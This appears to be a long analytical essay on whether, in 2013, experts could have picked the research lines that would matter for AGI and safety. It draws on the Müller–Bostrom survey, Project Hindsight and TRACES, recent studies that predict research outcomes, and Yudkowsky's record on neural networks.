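Someone who expects five years' warning should prefer Ord's advice to build up the field over an early start on a long shot. With one year's warning, the two are equally good. If the work also has to go through stages that take at least six years, both kinds of waiting fail, and only an early start has any chance. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on short warning and on research that adding researchers can't speed up. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can predict precisely when AI will transform the world, which is a reason for different people to follow different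 plans.

The last row corresponds to Amodei's approach, since research on present systems is more likely to apply to AGI if AGI grows out of them. With one year's warning, raising the chance that the first approach applies from 10% to 50% lifts the team's chance of success from 15% to 45%, a bigger gain than from any other change in the table. With five years' warning, the same change helps only about as much as training a second team. However, these figures also depend on the assumption that an approach that applies has the usual 8% chance per year of making AGI safe. Suppose the real figure for preference training is 1%, because people can't judge the work of a system more capable than they are. If the team keeps to the method for as long as it applies, the 58% falls to 26%, and the team would have done better to wait.

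## How well experts have picked the research that would matter

Starting safety research early helps only if someone can pick an approach with a good chance of applying. Amodei's choice of neural networks looks good today, but individual successes are easy to find in hindsight. A fairer test is what a whole group of experts said before anyone knew the answer.

### What experts chose in 2012 and 2013

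The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the closest thing to a record of how well experts have picked the research that would matter, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They sent a questionnaire to about 550 people, asking which research approaches might contribute the most to "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

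| Group | When asked | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford | December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of 250 (10%) |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) |
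| All | | 170 of 549 (31%) |

Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked.

| Rank | Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| 2= | Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| 2= | Brain algorithms found by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| 4 | Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| 5 | Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| 6 | Large datasets | 35.5% |
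| 7 | Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| 8 | Some method completely unknown at the time | 32.5% |
| 9= | Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| 9= | Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| 11 | Some other method that at least one researcher knew | 23.7% |
| 12 | Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| 13 | Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| 14 | No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| 15 | Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
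| 16 | Robotics | 4.1% |
| 17 | Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

Neural networks came fourth, just behind integrated cognitive architectures, which combine modules for memory, planning and perception in one system. The shares add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked 4.7 options. Someone ticking that many at random would have included neural networks 28% of the time. The experts included them 40% of the time, almost twice as often as logic. Hardware and datasets, the other two main contributors to deep learning's success, came fifth and sixth. This is better than guessing, but three in five respondents left neural networks out even though they could have ticked them without dropping another option.

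Some of the figures look unreliable. The 2.6% result for Bayesian nets is probably a misprint, since no whole number of people out of 170 comes to that percentage, although the same figure appears on the survey's results page on PT-AI, the website of the 2011 conference. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only seven answered "never" to the next question, which was about the year by which such a machine would be as likely as not to exist. At least 23 people either contradicted themselves or skipped part of the survey.

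### What the question could measure

Müller and Bostrom included this question mainly to make people think about what high-level machine intelligence would involve before estimating when it would arrive. They also checked whether people who favoured certain approaches expected it sooner, and found no relevant correlation. They called the options an eclectic mix and did not attach much significance to the particular choices.

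A tick could mean anything from "this might help a little" to "this is how someone will build it". The question also didn't separate direct from indirect relevance, and faster hardware helps nearly every method. Some options were also broad. Cognitive science is a whole discipline, and "artificial neural networks" covers both Rosenblatt's perceptron and AlexNet. The list didn't include deep learning or text prediction, so the survey can't show whether anyone expected language models.

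The "completely unknown" option is the most relevant to the unforeseeability claim. About 55 people ticked it, and the transformer could count as a method nobody knew in 2012. But respondents could also tick neural networks, and anyone who ticked both would have been right about both if the transformer counts as a new method within an old line of research.

The ranking also depends on who replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts and that the largest group came from the AGI conferences. Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer, got 46% among the AGI participants and no votes from the most cited authors. Without the AGI group, its overall share would drop from 29% to about 16%.

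Müller and Bostrom found no other significant differences between the groups. The most cited authors answered several months after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, yet they did not stand out for their support of neural networks. But only 29 of them answered, so the share supporting neural networks would have had to differ from the AGI group's by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

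The 2025 AAAI panel asked a sharper question, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, but nobody can mark those answers yet.

### Steady work and insight

People have studied predictions of when AI would arrive much more than predictions of which methods would matter. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated predictions and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. If true, this would cast doubt on experts' other judgments about AI. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and several people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

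A forecast that gets the date wrong may also still pick the right research. Someone who said in 1960 that neural networks would produce AGI by 1980 would have been badly wrong about the date, but possibly right that neural networks would lead to AGI.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work on a problem that people can be confident of solving with enough effort and resources. The steady improvement of computer chips is an extreme example. Insight means that somebody has to have a new idea first. Project managers who aren't directly involved in a project can often estimate how long the grind will take. Insight is much harder to predict, and Armstrong and colleagues compared it to predicting when someone would prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

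Armstrong and colleagues' review of Kurzweil's predictions gives some support to the idea that grind, meaning progress through sustained work rather than new insights, is easier to forecast. In a 1999 book, Kurzweil described the world of 2009, mostly by projecting trends in computing. Nine volunteers judged his statements, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive because many of the statements were specific, though they had no baseline for how well another forecaster would have done. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

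Language models have advanced through both kinds of progress. Attention was an insight, while going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was largely grind. By 2020, researchers had formulas that predicted how much the prediction score would improve. The relevance of a line of research may therefore become easier to forecast as the line matures. A bet on larger language models in 2020 depended much less on ideas that nobody had yet had than a bet on neural networks did in 2012.

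Armstrong and colleagues also examined two forecasts in detail. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed a summer project at Dartmouth, where they hoped ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in two months. The organisers knew computers well, had divided the problem sensibly and gave plausible reasons, but they badly underestimated the difficulty. Ten years later Dreyfus, an outsider, attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI* and correctly expected its optimism to fade. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a reasonable observer at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth organisers over Dreyfus.

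The Dartmouth proposal was very wrong about the difficulty, but it did better than Dreyfus at identifying the research that would matter. Among its several topics it listed "neuron nets", the line of research that led to today's systems. Dreyfus was right about the obstacles, including the ambiguity of language, but he concluded that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines and that in the long run people should think about "non-digital automata". Programs running on digital chips later learned to handle ambiguous language.

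Failures are easier to predict than successes, because most lines of research fail. If one line in twenty succeeds, a critic who rejects all of them will be right 95% of the time but won't help find the one that works. Similarly, a group that names enough approaches will probably include the right one. The Dartmouth list and the 2012–13 survey both benefit from this.

The task itself is part of the difficulty. According to research that Armstrong and colleagues cite, experts judge best when a task repeats, when they quickly learn whether they were right, and when they can break the problem into parts. Someone who picks a research line for its value in thirty years may make that choice only once or twice in a career and may retire before learning the result.

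### Tracing inventions back to their research

In the 1960s, two American studies worked backward from finished technologies to find the research that had made them possible.

The first study, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), was meant to show the Department of Defense what it had gained from its research spending. Teams of specialists examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile and the C-141 cargo aircraft. They looked for science and technology that each system's predecessor had lacked, and traced it back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. Of the 710 events they documented, 61% were aimed at a specific system's needs, and only about 0.3% came from undirected research, meaning research with no application in view.

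The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) followed five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. About 70% of the events it found were undirected research.

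Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, a window of about 20 years, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. In the TRACES histories, 70% of the undirected events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the events aimed at an application. A 20-year window therefore removes far more undirected research than applied research. The table applies such a window to 100 typical TRACES events, assuming all the final development work fell inside it.

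| Kind of work | Events in the full history | Events in the last 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected research | 70 | 21 |
| Research aimed at an application | 20 | 12 |
| Development | 10 | 10 |
| Undirected share | 70% | 49% |

The shorter window lowers the undirected share from 70% to about half, still far above 0.3%, so other differences must account for the rest of the gap. Hindsight compared weapons with earlier weapons of the same kind, which left out any basic science that both generations used. Sherwin and Isenson's earlier summary, *Project Hindsight*, reported that only 10% of the innovations existed when the older system was designed. TRACES chose inventions that were new in kind, which probably depended more on recent basic science. Its teams also classified events independently, without detailed common rules, and each study's conclusion suited the agency that paid for it.

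Counting events also has the weakness of giving every event the same weight. The transistor changed almost all later electronics, yet it counts no more than a small improvement to a fuse. The Hindsight report warned against treating its findings as a case against basic research, and said people who knew nothing of wave mechanics were hardly likely to have invented the transistor.

Hindsight found that the Defense Department began developing at least three systems after being wrongly assured that all the necessary knowledge already existed. For the Lance missile, one of the three, about 41% of the events happened after development had started. Even engineers who knew what they were building and expected to finish it within years could not say what new knowledge it would take, and choosing research for AGI in 2013 was a much harder task.

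However, more than 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon system. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, made in reply to the many-designs claim, that a result can be useful without anyone guessing the whole design. The support is only partial because weapons built in the same period by the same industry have a lot in common.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also looked at a sample of important scientific contributions by people who were not recognised experts. Their colleagues knew about the work but disagreed sharply about the merit of the approach that later proved useful. In each case, the researcher broke with the group, moved elsewhere and found new funding. The Office concluded that every field needs several independent sources of money.

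This sounds like the history of neural networks, but it does not mean that a funder should prefer people whose colleagues doubt them. Both studies started from technologies that worked, so they could not show how many equally promising lines of research had failed. Suppose there are 1,000 lines of research, 50 of which eventually matter, and a study finds that 40 of those 50 began with a break from the researchers' colleagues. If 760 of the 950 failures began the same way, then 40 of the 800 lines that began with a break succeeded. That is 5%, the same success rate as for all 1,000 lines, so knowing that a line began with a break would not help a funder predict whether it would matter.

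To know whether anyone can pick winners, researchers have to record predictions before the results are known, and keep the failures.

### Predicting the next experiment

Some recent experiments come closer to doing this, over much shorter periods. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues presented pairs of competing research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers. The test used 1,585 pairs published after their language model's training data ended, so the answers could not have been in that data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

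Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs of research ideas and let it search for related papers. When tested on other pairs, it picked the better idea 77% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without this training, did no better than guessing. In a smaller test on language-processing research, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time and the trained system 64.4%. On unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

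The human result is striking because the experts were judging work in their own field that would take months rather than decades to test. The test was small, so it can't rule out that experts are slightly better than chance. It also covered only ideas that somebody had thought worth writing up, so it left out the obviously bad ones, which experts may be good at rejecting. The contrast between o3 and the trained system suggests that feedback matters a lot, because the trained system had learned from thousands of earlier outcomes, far more than a researcher normally gets to compare with a prediction.

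In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues tested reviewers' judgments of new research ideas by having researchers carry out the ideas. Reviewers had previously rated ideas from a language model above ideas from human experts. The team randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours on one and wrote a short paper about it. When reviewers scored the finished projects, scores for the language model's ideas dropped much more than scores for the experts' ideas, eliminating the language model's lead. The reviewers who rated the original ideas had evidently rewarded something that made ideas sound good but did not hold up in the experiments.

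*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) tested a narrower task, picking the better of two competing solutions to a machine-learning problem. Across 18,438 pairs, language models given a checked analysis of the data picked correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models predicted the results instead of running the programs, so the time horizon was even shorter.

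These experiments show that some research results are predictable, but they measure only which idea scores better on a fixed test soon afterwards. Early scores can be a poor guide to long-term relevance. Generative pretraining helped revive deep networks in speech recognition, although most of the improvement came from other changes. Someone who accurately forecast the early results would have favoured pretraining but been wrong about why it succeeded. An idea can also score poorly because the chips or data it needs don't exist yet, as happened to neural networks for much of their history.

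Errors also build up over a long forecast. Suppose that whether a line matters in thirty years depends on ten successive choices between two options, and a forecaster gets each one right 77% of the time, independently. The chance of predicting all ten is:

0.77^10 = 7%

Guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the forecaster does about 75 times better than chance but is still nearly always wrong. At 63.6%, the accuracy for unpublished ideas, the forecaster would succeed about 1% of the time. Real accuracy would probably decline further along the chain, because the later choices involve methods that nobody has invented at the start.

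However, a funder can make the ten predictions one at a time, starting each from the known result of the previous experiment. With 77% accuracy, the funder would then back the better option in roughly three cases out of four. In his bridge analogy, Sinick expected AGI research to advance this way. Research that can't be tested until AGI exists, such as much of agent foundations, gets no such corrections.

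## Whether the deep-learning successes refute the pessimists

Neural-network researchers got such corrections all the time, because they could test an idea within days or weeks. The systems they eventually built look like a counterexample to Sinick's pessimism. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

- In 2013 deep learning had succeeded only at narrow tasks.
- It was already on the path to today's broadly capable AI systems.
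- Therefore people could have recognised in 2013 that it was relevant to general AI.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the premise that the evidence available in 2013 set deep learning apart from other research. A winning scratch card is already a winner when the shop sells it, but nobody can tell by looking at it.

Some people argued along these lines before anyone knew the outcome. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) extrapolated regularities in the recent progress of deep learning and put a reasonably high probability on human-level AI within five to ten years. It conceded that the future of science is very hard to predict and that the better side in such a debate might win by only 60% to 40%. Ten years later people still disagree about whether AGI exists, but the systems in dispute came from deep learning, the line of research whose progress the paper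 had extrapolated.

Critics on LessWrong have since made the argument in hindsight, usually against Yudkowsky. They say he dismissed neural networks and favoured approaches that did not lead to language models. One defender replied that the neural networks of 2007 did not point to modern ones, because researchers still had to find the right architectures and buy fast enough computers. Around 2017, another commenter thought deep learning alone was probably not general intelligence, but considered it unsafe to assume that nobody was making progress towards it.

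### What language models inherited

Deep learning's strength as a counterexample depends partly on how much of it survived. The table covers the main components of deep networks in the early 2010s, plus attention, which came slightly later.

| Component | Date and origin | Use in large language models today |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970; David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it for neural networks in 1986 | Trains practically all of them |
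| Training on graphics processors | Several groups in the 2000s, including Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford in 2009 | Standard, on these or similar chips |
| Activation functions that don't flatten out for large inputs | Kunihiko Fukushima, 1969; revived around 2010 | Standard, mostly in smoother versions |
| Dropout | Hinton and colleagues, 2012 | Many developers leave it out of pretraining |
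| Layer-by-layer pretraining | Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, 2006 | Abandoned |
| Convolution | Fukushima, 1980; LeCun trained it with backpropagation in 1989 | Not in the standard design for text, though some models use it for images or sound |
| Attention | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014 | Central to nearly all of them |

Dropout, layer-by-layer pretraining and convolution each solved a fairly limited problem. Dropout, for example, matters less when most of the training text is used only once or a few times. Backpropagation works on any network whose output changes smoothly enough with its weights, so researchers kept using it as network designs changed.

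Researchers were already using neural networks to predict text before 2013. In 2003, Bengio and colleagues published a network that predicted the next word from the previous few. In 2011, Sutskever, James Martens and Hinton trained a recurrent network for five days on eight graphics processors to predict the next character. It wrote mostly real words in passable grammar, but the text made little sense. Someone in 2013 could have found these precursors of GPT-2, but would have had little reason to pick them out.

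Several important components did not exist yet. One was the residual connection, from 2015, in which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

output = input + change computed by the layer

The error signal can then travel back through the additions without shrinking, so researchers can train networks with a hundred layers or more. The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses these connections around every layer.

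In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT studied which innovations had made training more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and the team estimated that others would add less than another factor of 10.

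"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" found much of the missing gain in training efficiency by comparing designs at different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, grew with the amount of computing used. Extrapolating from this, the paper could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

A toy example shows how an advantage can grow this way. Suppose the avoidable error of an older design falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing, and that of a newer design falls in proportion to C^−0.06. If they perform equally at C = 1, the newer design needs only C^(5/6) to match the older one, so it saves a factor of:

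C ÷ C^(5/6) = C^(1/6)

The saving is about 3 when C is 1,000, which a researcher might consider useful but unremarkable. It rises to 10 when C is a million and 100 when C is a trillion.

This result helps the pessimists. The transformer, the most valuable algorithmic change of the period, came after 2013, and small experiments would have understated its value. But its inventors were working within deep learning, so a funder who had backed the whole line would have backed the transformer without foreseeing it. More computing also contributed more than better algorithms did. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took roughly 45 million times as much computation as training AlexNet.

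In a 2014 online discussion, one participant remarked that deep learning had gained few theoretical insights since 1999. The participant thought it a very interesting question whether the approach could reach general AI with only modest new theory, and described the general consensus as "probably not". If the remark is right, the relevant ideas had been in print for well over a decade, and nobody could have judged the approach's prospects from its theory, which had barely changed while its results improved enormously. In 2013 Yudkowsky measured the field's progress by how much less confused people were about cognition, and by that measure deep learning would not have stood out.

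### Testing the three claims

Sinick claimed that no known research programme had a reasonable chance of producing AGI, partly because he would probably have heard of one if it existed. But Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and at the end of 2011 Legg publicly gave 2028 as his mean estimate for human-level AI. By June 2013, DeepMind was training networks to play Atari games, though it had not yet published the results. So a programme existed, and Sinick was wrong to infer otherwise from not having heard of one.

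It is harder to settle whether deep learning had a reasonable chance of leading to AGI. Suppose one observer in 2013 gave it a 13.5% chance, the figure from the earlier example, and another gave it 2%. If deep learning does lead to AGI, the first observer gave the true outcome 6.75 times as much probability and deserves more trust. But both thought that outcome unlikely, and one success can't show which estimate was right.

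Sinick's claim that some research under way at the time would contribute to general AI, but not necessarily in a foreseeable way, has held up better. He was clearly right that narrow advances would contribute. Whether their contribution was foreseeable depends on how specific a forecast has to be. By the end of 2013, the speech, image and transfer results gave people good reason to rank deep learning near the top of the candidate routes to general AI, but almost no reason to expect that the most general systems would come from predicting text or that attention would replace recurrence.

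People can always claim that a success was foreseeable by defining the category broadly enough. In the discussion under *[Link] AlphaGo*, a LessWrong post about the Go program, one commenter defined neural networks so broadly that they included basically every possible route to AGI. Another replied that "enormously broad" was just another way of saying "not very useful". That is a fair criticism of the commenter's definition, but "deep networks trained by backpropagation" is much narrower. It excludes logical agents, hand-built cognitive architectures and most Bayesian networks, all of which had serious supporters in 2013, so a funder could have used that category to decide what to fund.

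The many-designs claim, that work tied to one design rarely applies to another, has done worst as a general rule. Backpropagation carried over from image recognisers to translators and then to language models, and preference training moved from simulated robots to chatbots. However, the claim describes the tiling paper quite well. Its theorems are about agents that act on proofs, nobody has built a leading AI system of that kind, and a theorem usually stops applying when its assumptions fail. Sinick was wrong to infer from the number of possible designs that almost all early work would fail to carry over, because researchers can often reuse a training method when the design changes.

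### How the people of 2013 did

Sinick doubted that the first AGI would come from filling in the details of current neural-network research. If language models lead to AGI, he was wrong about the line of research, though the transformer was arguably more than a detail. He had also guessed at a collection of specialised modules, whereas a language model is usually one network trained in one way. He was closer on goals, because although training minimises a precise measure of error, nobody can write down a formula for the finished model's goals.

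In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Sinick also said he would bet very heavily that some other activities would reduce the risk from AI more cheaply than this kind of research. His examples were making people more rational, spreading concern for global welfare, and building the skills of people who have that concern. The lack of practical results from the tiling work supports his view, and the success of neural networks isn't evidence against it.

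Yudkowsky was right that AI research had made progress and that its ideas could carry over between designs. But his example of obvious progress was Pearl's work on Bayesian networks. Researchers still use them for diagnosis and causal reasoning, but they are not a component of today's language models. Yudkowsky was one of the best-informed people in the thread and was confident that relevant work existed, yet he chose a line of research that has contributed little to the most general systems. This is evidence for Sinick's view that relevant research was hard to identify.

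The commenter who backed narrow progress on learning did better, but barely ranked it above perhaps a dozen other fields. A funder who took this literally and split the money equally among them all would have given machine learning about a thirteenth, or 8%. The same commenter was fairly accurate about agent foundations, predicting that even a very successful programme of theoretical safety research might leave people with many interesting ideas and few clues about which mattered most.

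Nothing that followed contradicts Steinhardt's remark that most machine-learning research was irrelevant to AGI. Muehlhauser was right to expect machine learning, but the core of a language model is simpler than the kluge he had in mind, though companies now surround it with a lot of other software.

### What Yudkowsky had said about neural networks

Yudkowsky had written about neural networks at length well before the 2013 thread. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, dates his main essay on the subject to 17 November 2008 and reproduces a summary of it. According to the summary, people portrayed logical AI and connectionist AI (an older term for neural-network research) as two great opposing sides, when they were just two of many possible designs. Sinick later started from a similar premise, but Yudkowsky used it to argue that the failure of logical AI was no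 reason to expect neural networks to succeed.

In the essay he complained that people had been marketing neural networks as a revolutionary idea for thirty years. He noted that the networks had not produced real AI in that time, but added that this alone didn't support any particular conclusion. In another post he asked why enthusiasts compared their networks to a human brain instead of an earthworm's, and said a standard network resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He admired one robot that ran on about twenty artificial neurons, because its builders knew exactly what each one did.

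He also thought that when neural networks worked, they did so because they approximated Bayesian reasoning. One of his examples is exact. Suppose a spam filter starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a message is spam. It then sees two words, one of which is three times as common in spam as in other messages and the other twice as common. If the words occur independently within each kind of message, Bayes' rule gives:

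odds = 1/4 × 3 × 2 = 1.5, so probability = 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6

A single artificial neuron can do the same calculation if its weights are the logarithms of those ratios:

ln(1/4) + ln 3 + ln 2 = 0.405

1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.405) = 0.6

The second line is the logistic function, which many early networks used. The example shows that neural and Bayesian methods can overlap, but it didn't help anyone predict which would scale. The successful networks learned their weights from data, and nobody had to know what the weights meant.

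His most accurate statement was a warning about safety, also from 2008. He wrote that decades of slow adjustment had made neural networks more powerful, but that users had no idea how the networks made decisions. In his nightmare scenario, people would have mature, powerful and publicly available AI techniques that they could not use to build a safe AI without redoing decades of work. Researchers can now interpret some parts of neural networks, but they still can't explain most of what a large one does.

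In a 2010 discussion, Yudkowsky stopped short of saying that the machine learning of the time could not produce AGI. He said that nearly all the work presented as AGI failed immediately, but he attributed this to selection, because a sensible academic with a good solution to part of the problem would call it ordinary AI to protect their reputation. This was a shrewd point, since AlexNet's makers presented it as an image classifier, and anyone who had searched only for projects that claimed to be building AGI would have missed it.

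### The dispute over what he predicted

His critics think someone who expected neural networks to succeed would not have written these things. Defenders reply that he was attacking the bad argument that a network must become intelligent because it shares some features with the brain. They say his real objection was to systems nobody could understand or make safe. One defender added that almost everyone got the timing wrong, since in 2008 even enthusiasts' best results were on simple tasks such as reading handwritten digits.

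Another defender suggested that if Yudkowsky had foreseen modern networks, he might have kept quiet to avoid speeding up dangerous research. A critic replied that someone with that worry would have avoided the subject instead of disparaging it. Yudkowsky could also have published a hash of his prediction, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but lets anyone check it once the author releases the original. The defender eventually accepted that the record was evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment of what would work, though not necessarily against his judgment of what people could make safe. That seems right. The argument he attacked was bad, but he never gave neural networks credit for the better arguments that became available after 2011.

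Yudkowsky has admitted much of this. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said the deep-learning revolution had changed his views a lot. He said that in his debate with Hanson he had concentrated on AI that improves itself and had overlooked a more boring route to rapid progress, which was using 10,000 of Google's AI chips on a problem. He described his argument about self-improvement as correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo objected that the argument was incorrect because it also assumed that nothing else would make self-improvement less important. Yudkowsky accepted the point, though he said the boring route was harder to foresee in 2008 than in 2018.

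Later in the same series, Yudkowsky told Ngo that he counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who he thought had made something like an advance prediction of it. He still didn't believe that developers could match human performance simply by scaling up the same design to about 300 trillion weights. When Ngo asked what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before AGI, he couldn't think of any particular prediction. He said he wasn't supposed to know such things, apart from rare flashes of predictability. This is close to Sinick's 2013 position, though Yudkowsky was talking about which abilities would come first, not which research would matter.

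In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected transformers to go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

### The lines that faded

Other approaches to AI besides deep learning also looked promising in 2013. IBM's Watson had beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but in 2022 IBM sold much of the health business it had built around Watson. Vicarious announced in October 2013 that its brain-inspired software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out programs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022, but the method its software used is not part of today's leading models. The European Union's Human Brain Project also began in October 2013, inspired by the hope of simulating a whole human brain, and ended in 2023 without doing so.

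Supporters of Bayesian methods made some of the same arguments that people now make for deep learning. One LessWrong commenter, citing a 2013 review of brain research, described hierarchical Bayesian models as the state of the art in machine learning and a close match for how the cerebral cortex works. If the commenter had been right, people might now cite the remark as proof that the future of AI was predictable in 2013.

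Deep learning looked more promising than the other lines of research that attracted attention. It had results in both speech and vision, whereas Watson's victory came from a large system built mainly for one quiz show, and the Human Brain Project had only just started. If five lines had looked equally promising and one had succeeded, someone who picked at random would have had a 20% chance of choosing it and wouldn't deserve much credit. Choosing deep learning deserves more credit than that, though the fading of the other lines is still a reason to be less confident that its success was predictable.

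### Being right and having good reason

Someone can also back the right line of research for poor reasons. Legg's forecast looks excellent for its date, and he based it partly on the growth of computing power, which turned out to be crucial. But according to one of Yudkowsky's defenders, Legg was equally enthusiastic about new discoveries in neuroscience, which he expected to supply many of the components of AGI. The transformer owes very little to those discoveries. DeepMind chose the right broad line of research, but companies developed today's language models by following a plan quite different from the one DeepMind's founders started with.

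A common argument for neural networks was that people are intelligent and think with networks of neurons, so artificial networks must be able to produce intelligence. At best this shows that some network could do it, not that researchers could find that network by gradient descent, or with the computers they would have within a few decades. Someone who relied on this argument in 2008 was right about this line of research but had weak grounds for confidence. By the end of 2013 the same person could cite measured results from several fields.

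The evidence had therefore changed more than the theory. Yudkowsky's scepticism in 2008 was reasonable given how little neural networks could do then, but leaving them out of the June 2013 discussion was a mistake. AlexNet's results were eight months old by then, and a participant who followed computer vision could have cited them in answer to Sinick's question about which research programmes had a reasonable chance.

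### If general AI comes some other way

The counterexample is also a complete case of foreseeable relevance only if AGI comes from deep learning, which hasn't been settled. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that it was entirely reasonable to suspect another surprising revolution before AGI, and LeCun and others still expect language models to fall short of AGI.

Deep learning could still be relevant if AGI came by a different route. It would be directly relevant if it supplied only one part of the system, such as perception, and indirectly relevant even if the system used no neural networks. It has already brought money, chips and datasets into AI, and someone in the 2017 discussion suggested that solving perception would make work on symbolic methods more rewarding. But hardly anybody disputed that deep learning was indirectly relevant. Even Sinick expected narrow AI to help by making experiments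 possible.

The two observers who gave deep learning a 13.5% and a 2% chance show how much the open question matters. Suppose a reader begins by trusting them equally. If AGI does come from deep learning, the reader's trust in the more optimistic one should rise to 13.5 ÷ 15.5, or 87%. If it comes some other way, that trust should fall only slightly, to 86.5 ÷ 184.5, or 47%. A reader who is 70% sure that deep learning will lead to AGI should therefore trust the optimist with a probability of:

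0.7 × 87% + 0.3 × 47% = 75%
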